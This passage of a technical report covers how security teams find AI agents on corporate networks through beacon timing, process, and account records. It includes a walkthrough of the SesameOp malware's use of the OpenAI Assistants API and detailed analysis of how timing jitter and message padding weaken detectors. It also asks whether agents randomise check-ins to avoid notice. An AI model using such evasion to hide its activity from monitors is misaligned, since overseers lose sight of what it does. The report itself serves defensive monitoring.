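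|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's laptop | 61 | 4 at 17 minutes past | 0 | Interactive |
| Developer's laptop | 45 | 35 at 4 minutes past | 5 | Scheduled, mostly with someone present |
| Office server | 336 | 168 on the hour, 168 at half past | 256 | Scheduled, mostly unattended |

Four of the analyst's 61 runs fall in the same minute of the hour, which is about what chance would produce. The developer's laptop and the server clearly use timers. The server deserves attention first, because for 128 hours of the week nobody is there to notice or stop a bad action.

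These labels describe how the calls start and don't show whether an agent makes them. Activity outside working hours can also come from software that nobody is using. Canale and Soulis found two Windows services, part of the Claude Desktop and Codex applications, that run even if nobody has opened the application. If such a service contacts its provider, the log would show an AI product active at night on the laptop of someone who tried it once. Calls made while the screen is locked may also come from a long task that a person started before going to lunch.

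### Malware that uses a model provider

A connection to a model provider can also be command and control. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that Microsoft's incident responders discovered in July 2025, on a network where the attackers had been present for several months. The malware communicated through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for building custom agents, but it never used a model. The attackers treated an OpenAI account as a mailbox:

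1. The malware searched the account for a data store with the infected machine's name, and created one if there was none.
2. It downloaded the account's list of assistants and read their description fields, which contained "SLEEP", "Payload" or "Result".
3. If the description was "SLEEP", the malware fetched a message that set how long to wait. If it was "Payload", the malware fetched an encrypted command, deleted the message and ran the command.
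4. It posted the encrypted output as a new message, and created an assistant with the description "Result" so that the attackers would find it.

The waiting time came from a message, so the attackers could change it whenever they liked. An edge sensor would have recorded visits to api.openai.com at times the attackers chose.

The server name can help identify a program that only behaves like an AI agent, but SesameOp contacted the same service as a real agent. Its main component was also called OpenAIAgent.Netapi64. An analyst who relied on names and marked every program that contacts OpenAI as an AI agent would have added the malware to the inventory, and an organisation that had approved OpenAI might then have ignored it.

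The program that opened the connection is a better clue. Microsoft published a query that groups connections to api.openai.com by program and counts each program's connections, the devices it connected from and the days it connected. A program that appears on one device, contacts OpenAI every day and isn't a known AI tool is worth investigating.

Account records could also help. The malware carried its own access key, for an account that OpenAI later disabled, so its requests would probably not have appeared in the victim's OpenAI records. Requests made with an employee's personal key would also be missing, so missing records are a reason to investigate the program but don't prove an attack. OpenAI planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but malware could use any provider feature that stores text for later retrieval in the same way.

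### Discovery products

Companies now sell products that look for agents in different places, such as the network, and each company tends to argue that its own choice is the right one. Corelight argues for the network because its sensor also covers devices without endpoint software. However, its labels, such as "AI coding assistant", describe only the destination of a connection.

Cloudflare's product is a proxy. Kagan and Steinberger explain in *Unmasking the Unseen* that it routes employees' traffic through Cloudflare's network, even from laptops outside the office. It links each use of an AI application to a user and a device, and administrators can mark the application as approved, unapproved or in review. The organisation has to let Cloudflare decrypt the traffic to get this report.

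Microsoft and CrowdStrike search the device. Microsoft says Defender can find more than 20 named agents on Windows and macOS. Canale and Soulis note that Microsoft's documentation describes no way of finding agents that aren't products, such as a home-made script. A separate page for administrators, which Microsoft (2026) calls Shadow AI, shows the number of devices and users for each agent and the dates of its first and latest activity. It can also show how many requests the agent made and how much data it sent, but these figures rely on network data, so they are available only if the organisation has enabled Microsoft's network access service.

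According to CrowdStrike (2026), its Falcon Guardian lists running and dormant agents and who deployed them. Columbus reports that a Fortune 500 company switched on Falcon Guardian's discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. The company had approved only 300. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without approval.

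The 300 and the 18,000 may not count the same thing. By Microsoft's definition, 6,000 employees with the same three coding tools on one laptop each would produce 18,000 entries from three products. If the 300 were approved products or projects, we could infer little about unauthorised use from the gap. CrowdStrike also cites unidentified outside research for a ratio of about 90 agents per employee. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far too few for the Fortune 500, so the ratio probably includes cloud agents or uses another definition. The 18,000 figure is good evidence that endpoint software can find many agents that a company hasn't listed, but much weaker evidence of how many of them broke a rule.

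CrowdStrike found these agents through software already on the devices, so it did not need beacon analysis to infer them from their traffic. CrowdStrike (2026) also announced a gateway for the last quarter of 2026 that would monitor calls to models and combine them with information about the user and device.

Registries and account records cover agents that don't run on an employee's device. In May, Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365, a system for managing an organisation's agents, along with previews of features for agents that have their own credentials. Microsoft says Defender collects information through Agent 365 such as an agent's name, version, tools and connected models, and the user accounts linked to its sessions. Some of this information depends on what developers choose to have their agents report.

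### A procedure that combines the records

An organisation with network, endpoint and account records can build its list in six steps:

1. Collect a month of connection and DNS logs from inside the address translation. Select contacts with known model services and dedicated address ranges, and search separately for rare destinations that might be relays.
2. Use the records of address assignments to replace each internal address with the device that held it at that moment.
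3. Match each connection to a process on the device by time, remote address and port. Set browsers aside, because most of their traffic to these services is chat.
4. Check whether the process acts on the model's output. Shells that it starts, MCP servers in its configuration and known agent software are all evidence of this.
5. Find the user and the access key in gateway, provider and sign-in records, and compare the result with the list of approved agents.
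6. Merge everything that has the same user, device and agent type into one entry. Then use the connection times to add when the agent was last active, whether it runs on a schedule and whether anyone is usually present.

The records will often disagree, and the disagreements are useful because each pattern has only a few likely explanations.

| Network log | Endpoint software | Company's AI account records | Likely explanations |
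|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a model service | No matching process | Any | Virtual machine, container, device without endpoint software, or wrong device |
| No contact | Agent found | No use | Local model, unlisted relay, or an agent that nobody is running |
| No contact | Agent found | Use recorded | Laptop outside the office |
| Contact with a model service | Process found | No use | Employee's personal key or subscription, or malware such as SesameOp |
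| No contact | Nothing found | Use recorded | Agent in a provider's cloud, unmanaged device elsewhere, or stolen key |

For the developer's hourly task, the network log would show connections to Anthropic at four minutes past the hour. The endpoint software would identify the Claude desktop app and the developer's Windows account, and the provider's records would show whether the company or the developer pays for it. The entry would read: Claude desktop app, developer's laptop, developer's account, hourly on weekdays while the laptop is open, last active at 17:04.

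## Randomised check-ins

Programs that deliberately add jitter to their check-in times usually keep it within fixed limits, which leaves a pattern that a detector can still measure. How much of the pattern it can measure depends on the statistic it uses, the length of the log and how the program picks each check-in time.

### The effect on intervals

Suppose that a timer with a mean interval T picks each interval at random, with every value within a fraction j of the mean equally likely. With a 30-minute mean and 50% jitter, the intervals lie between 15 and 45 minutes. The range is 2jT wide, and the variance of such an even spread is the square of its width divided by 12, so

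variance = (2jT)² / 12 = j²T² / 3

CV = √variance / T = j / √3

A Poisson process, where contacts arrive at random, has a CV of 1, but the timer's CV is only 0.58 even at 100% jitter. The table gives the other interval statistics for the same half-hourly timer.

| | 20% jitter | 50% jitter | 100% jitter | Poisson process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (minutes) | 24 to 36 | 15 to 45 | 0 to 60 | No upper limit |
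| Coefficient of variation | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Median absolute deviation / median | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Bowley skewness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of weekly count (mean 336) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 18 |

*Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) makes the general point that jitter "weakens strict periodicity rather than eliminating it" and recommends analysing how the intervals are distributed.

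The limits on the randomised intervals are also evidence, because random traffic rarely stays within them. In a Poisson process with a 30-minute mean, only 38% of intervals fall between 15 and 45 minutes, so ten in a row would do so in about one series in 15,000. Such a run is strong evidence when the hunter examines one pair, but weaker in a large search, because one or two of 20,000 pairs would pass by chance. The number would probably be higher, since the hunter has to estimate the mean from the same few intervals.

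The jitter percentage in a program's settings may not equal j. Active Countermeasures explains that Cobalt Strike subtracts its jitter from the delay, so a 30-second delay with 25% jitter gives intervals from 22.5 to 30 seconds. This range is 14% either side of the mean, so the CV is 0.08, whereas it would be 0.14 if j were 25%.

### Counts over a day or a week

A short wait and a long one partly cancel, so the number of check-ins in a long window varies much less than the intervals do. Researchers who study nerve cells use the same mathematics for the times at which a cell fires. For independent intervals, D'Onofrio, Lansky and Tamborrino (2019), in *Inhibition enhances the coherence in the Jacobi neuronal model*, give the result that the variance of the count divided by its mean equals the square of the CV. This holds for windows much longer than the interval. With the CV from above,

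variance of count / mean count = j² / 3

At 50% jitter, the variance in the number of check-ins is 1/12 of the mean. A half-hourly timer averages 336 check-ins a week, so the variance is 28 and the standard deviation is about 5. A Poisson process with the same mean would have a standard deviation of about 18.

Active Countermeasures' *Detecting Beacons With Jitter* describes a beacon with a one-minute interval that varies by up to 50% either way. Its hourly counts barely change over a day. The formula gives those counts a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 7.7 for random arrivals.

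The ratio is the same as Elastic's relative variance, and it is informative only if the windows are long enough. *Fractal features of dark, maintained, and driven neural discharges*, another study of nerve cells, notes that the ratio always approaches 1 as the windows get shorter. Adding 50% jitter to the half-hourly timer leaves its ratio in five-minute windows at 0.83, as before, because no window ever contains more than one check-in.

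The effect is weaker in real logs. If the sensor misses 60% of the check-ins at random, the ratio for the 50% timer rises from 0.08 to 0.63. If the sensor misses nothing but the laptop also makes 336 unrelated calls a week at random times, the ratio is 0.54. An agent that opens a different number of connections at each wake-up adds more variation, so it is better to count runs than connections. Unlike a timer, human activity tends to push the ratio above 1, because it comes in sessions.

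### Random intervals and random offsets

Two programs can check in at equally irregular intervals, yet one schedule can be much easier to find than the other. The difference depends on whether each program waits a random time after each check-in or adds a random offset to each time on a fixed schedule.

With random intervals, the errors accumulate. After n check-ins, the standard deviation of the timer's position relative to an exact schedule is

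jT × √(n / 3)

If each interval varies independently and uniformly by up to a fraction j of the period in either direction, the standard deviation of the accumulated timing error reaches half a period after n = 3 / (4j²) check-ins. That is about 19 check-ins at 20% jitter and three at 50%. For a half-hourly timer with 20% jitter, the start time therefore barely helps predict when in the half-hour a check-in will fall after less than ten hours.

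When each check-in is randomly offset from a fixed clock time, the errors don't accumulate. If one check-in is late, the interval before it is long and the interval after it tends to be short, so successive intervals have a correlation of −0.5. *Patterns of interval correlations in neural oscillators with adaptation* (2013) shows that negative correlations make a series more regular over long periods than independent intervals with the same coefficient of variation.

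The table compares two half-hourly timers, each with a CV of 0.29. The clock-based one checks in at a random moment within a 21-minute range around each scheduled time.

| | Random intervals, 50% jitter | Random offsets from a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 15 to 45 minutes, evenly spread | 9 to 51 minutes, mostly near 30 |
| Correlation between successive intervals | 0 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation of weekly count | 5 | 0.5 |
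| Height of the 30-minute peak in a week's periodogram, relative to chance | 1 | 44 |

The last two values for the clock come from physics. Klatt, Kim and Torquato (2020), in *Cloaking the Underlying Long-Range Order of Randomly Perturbed Lattices*, studied points randomly shifted from a regular grid. A clock with random offsets is the one-dimensional case, with time in place of distance. The variance of the count stays bounded however long the window is, and the spectral peaks of the original grid usually survive.

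The peaks disappear only for particular distributions of the offsets, such as when they are spread evenly over exactly one period. Even then, the variance of the check-in count is only about one-third, so a hunter who finds no peak can still test the counts.

A day's log is often enough to tell the two kinds of timer apart. A half-hourly timer produces about 47 intervals a day, and the correlation estimated from them has a standard error of about 0.15. A true value of −0.5 is therefore more than three standard errors from zero. The test needs a nearly complete log with little other traffic, because each extra connection splits an interval in two.

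### How the spectral peak fades

An exact half-hourly timer has a peak in a week's periodogram that is 336 times the chance level. Random intervals reduce it quickly. The formula that D'Onofrio and colleagues give for the spectrum of independent intervals simplifies, at the timer's average frequency, to

height relative to chance = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ = sin(2πj) / (2πj) and the angle is in radians

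The peak is about 30 times the chance level at 10% jitter, 7 times at 20%, and equal to it at 50%. A longer log doesn't raise the peak relative to chance, although it would with a fixed clock.

At 20% jitter, a frequency method can still find the timer. The peak's average height is below the shuffling threshold from the earlier weekly example, which was about 12 times the chance level. But jitter spreads the peak over about 30 neighbouring frequencies, with periods from roughly 29 to 31 minutes, and chance variation will usually lift at least one of them above the threshold. Averaging neighbouring frequencies before applying a threshold would make the peak easier to recognise, although at 50% jitter there is almost no peak left to average.

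Autocorrelation fades in a similar way as jitter increases. With one-minute bins, a connection from an exact half-hourly timer is 30 times as likely as chance to be followed by another 30 minutes later. At 20% jitter it is 2.5 times as likely, and at 50% it is no more likely than chance. A gap remains even at 50%, because no check-in follows another within 15 minutes.

Detection software has to allow for this spreading. Elastic's beaconing model has a setting for the maximum jitter assumed for a periodic beacon, as a fraction of the period. Another setting is the minimum autocorrelation for slow beacons. Lowering this minimum generally finds more malware but produces more false alarms.

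### Tests with varied delay and jitter

Active Countermeasures ran Cobalt Strike nine times with different settings in a laboratory. Six runs used a single server. The CVs below are calculated assuming that the program spreads its intervals evenly over the range.

| Delay and jitter | Intervals (seconds) | Calculated CV | Histogram in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds, 0% | 30 | 0 | One bar and three outliers |
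| 30 seconds, 10% | 27 to 30 | 0.03 | Sharp peak, one outlier at 33 seconds |
| 30 seconds, 25% | 22.5 to 30 | 0.08 | Roughly bell-shaped, centred on 26 seconds |
| 10 seconds, 25% | 7.5 to 10 | 0.08 | Close to the predicted values |
| 300 seconds, 25% | 225 to 300 | 0.08 | Many separate peaks |
| 30 seconds, 99% | 0.3 to 30 | 0.57 | Wide, beginning to lose its bell shape |

Although the calculated CV is the same, the 300-second run looks far more random than the 10-second run, mainly because it has less data. A 300-second delay with 25% jitter produces about 330 check-ins a day, spread over some 75 one-second bars, so each bar contains only four or five. The 30-second run has about ten times as many check-ins and about a tenth as many bars. An agent's half-hourly timer would produce an even more ragged histogram, so a hunter would need wider bars or several days of logs.

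RITA rated the 30-second channel as critical both without jitter and with 25% jitter. In the 25% run, it was one of three critical results among about 100 connections. But RITA also flagged the malware's rare browser identification in both runs, so the rating doesn't show the effect of timing alone. The tests show how jitter changes a histogram, but they don't give a detection rate for each level of jitter.

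In the other three runs, the malware divided its check-ins between two relay servers. When it alternated between them, each server's traffic looked like a beacon with twice the delay. By calculation, it was also slightly more regular, because each interval was the sum of two waits and part of their variation cancelled. When the malware chose a server at random, the CV for each server was about 0.71 even without jitter, which is higher than the CV of the timer in the first table at 100% jitter. Combining a device's contacts with both servers would restore the original series.

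Sohail tested RITA on simulated agent traffic with and without 20% jitter, but the results give little evidence of jitter's effect because RITA scored every kind of traffic 0, even strictly periodic malware. Sohail attributes the malware's score to the runs lasting only 60 seconds, which gave RITA too few connections to analyse.

For agents, Sohail instead attributes the score to irregular timing. But the simulated agent that worked through a task made roughly 12 requests in a run, or one about every five seconds on average, so too few connections could also explain its score. Separating the two explanations would require a day-long test.

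More elaborate models may cope better with jitter. In *Lurking in the shadows*, Mahboubi, Luong and colleagues (2025) combined a model that infers hidden states behind the logged events with one that separates a time series into its components. They tested it on 14 benchmark datasets and one synthetic one. It detected beaconing with up to 90% accuracy where existing techniques failed, and its precision was up to four times that of statistical methods. Both figures are best cases, and they are for malware rather than AI agents.

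### Randomised message sizes

Some malware also varies the size of its messages. Merlin, an open-source attack tool, adds a random amount of padding to each one. By default, a check-in of 1,586 bytes can grow to any size up to 5,682 bytes.

Active Countermeasures' *Measuring Data Jitter Using RCR* proposes a measure of this variation called the range coverage ratio. The software divides the range between a pair's smallest and largest messages into buckets of equal width, after removing outliers, and calculates

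range coverage ratio = buckets with enough messages / all buckets in the range

| Traffic | Connections tested | Range coverage ratio | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin, with padding | 3 | 53% to 77% | 63% |
| Ordinary background services | 6 | 5% to 28% | 17% |
| Cobalt Strike, without padding | 5 | 4% to 6% | 5% |

Padding removed the repeated sizes that normally reveal malware, but it made Merlin's traffic differ from ordinary traffic in a new way. Active Countermeasures cautions that 14 connections are far too few for firm conclusions and that the tool isn't ready for production use.

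The measure would probably need different settings for agents. If an agent's requests grow from 8,000 to 400,000 bytes during a day, that range contains 39,200 ten-byte buckets. The 68 model calls in the developer's day could fill at most 0.2% of them. Much wider buckets would help, but a busy agent might then fill most of them and look like padded malware.

### Detection without intervals

*Striking Back At Cobalt* avoids the problem of jitter by classifying one connection at a time. The paper uses Cobalt Strike configured to imitate traffic to Amazon, the jQuery code library and the restaurant chain Smashburger. It trains random forests on standard flow data, mainly packet counts, sizes and connection flags. These features don't include the time between connections, so randomising it should make little difference.

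Size was generally the most useful feature. Under the Amazon disguise, a check-in without commands always sent the minimum amount of data, which made it easy to identify. The attackers' jitter changed when these check-ins occurred but not how large they were.

In the main experiments, mean F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1. One of the hardest cases was encrypted traffic disguised as Amazon traffic and mixed with general web traffic, where only 160 of roughly 74,000 connections were malicious. Using the more detailed of two sets of flow data, the classifier found 87% of the malicious connections, and 99% of the connections it flagged were malicious.

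Models performed worse on encrypted traffic from real attacks when their training data didn't include the disguise those attacks used. Models trained on those attacks scored between 0.92 and 0.98 with the detailed flow data. The researchers excluded connection length from the features because it mostly reflected their virtual laboratory.

An agent's heartbeat in a fresh session might be recognisable in the same way, but none of the training data came from agents.

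### Why randomness says little about intent

Ordinary schedulers also shift their jobs to avoid overloading servers. Many use a fixed offset, as Claude Code and OpenClaw do, so evenly spaced jobs stay evenly spaced. GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification*, a draft for its automated agent workflows, calculates the offset from the workflow's name and location. An hourly workflow might always start at 43 minutes past the hour. OpenClaw users can change the size of its offset or turn it off.

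Other schedulers may add true randomness. Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, delays scheduled runs by a random time of less than two minutes, according to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*. If it picks a new delay for each hourly run, the CV is only 0.014 and the spectral peak keeps more than 99% of its height. A hunter would easily find this schedule, and the random delay would not be an attempt to hide it.

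The timing of an agent's traffic can also be very irregular without a randomiser. If the delays the model chooses in a Claude Code /loop were spread evenly between the one-minute and one-hour limits, the CV would be 0.56, almost the same as the 0.57 calculated for Cobalt Strike at 99% jitter. The simulated working agent in Sohail's test has a CV of 0.53. These values are close even though only the malware varies its timing to avoid detection.

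The shape of the histogram doesn't show why a program randomises its check-ins. A flat block of intervals with sharp edges suggests that the program draws its waits from a random number generator, which both malware and an update checker designed to avoid overloading its server might do. Evidence of identity, such as which program opened the connection, doesn't depend on timing and is a better guide to motive.

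### Agents that randomise to avoid notice

No published report appears to document a deployed AI agent randomising its check-ins to avoid detection. SesameOp had an adjustable waiting time, but it was malware, not an AI agent.

*Characterizing AI-Assisted Bot Traffic in Darknet Data* covers programs that scan the internet for targets, not check-ins with a server. It analysed 192 million packets sent to unused internet addresses in 2021 and 2025, and describes deliberate pauses of 1 to 100 milliseconds between packets that smooth out the scanners' traffic. It calculates that 97.47% of modern bot traffic would stay below a simulated alarm threshold. The timing alone can't prove that the pauses are meant to avoid detection, because a scanner that limits its speed to avoid overloading a network could produce similar ones.

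The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no agent does this, since a connection log doesn't record why a program waited. The agent's own records sometimes include the reason. Anthropic says that a self-paced /loop prints its chosen delay and the reason for it at the end of each run, so an investigator with access to that session can check whether a 40-minute silence came from a slow software build.
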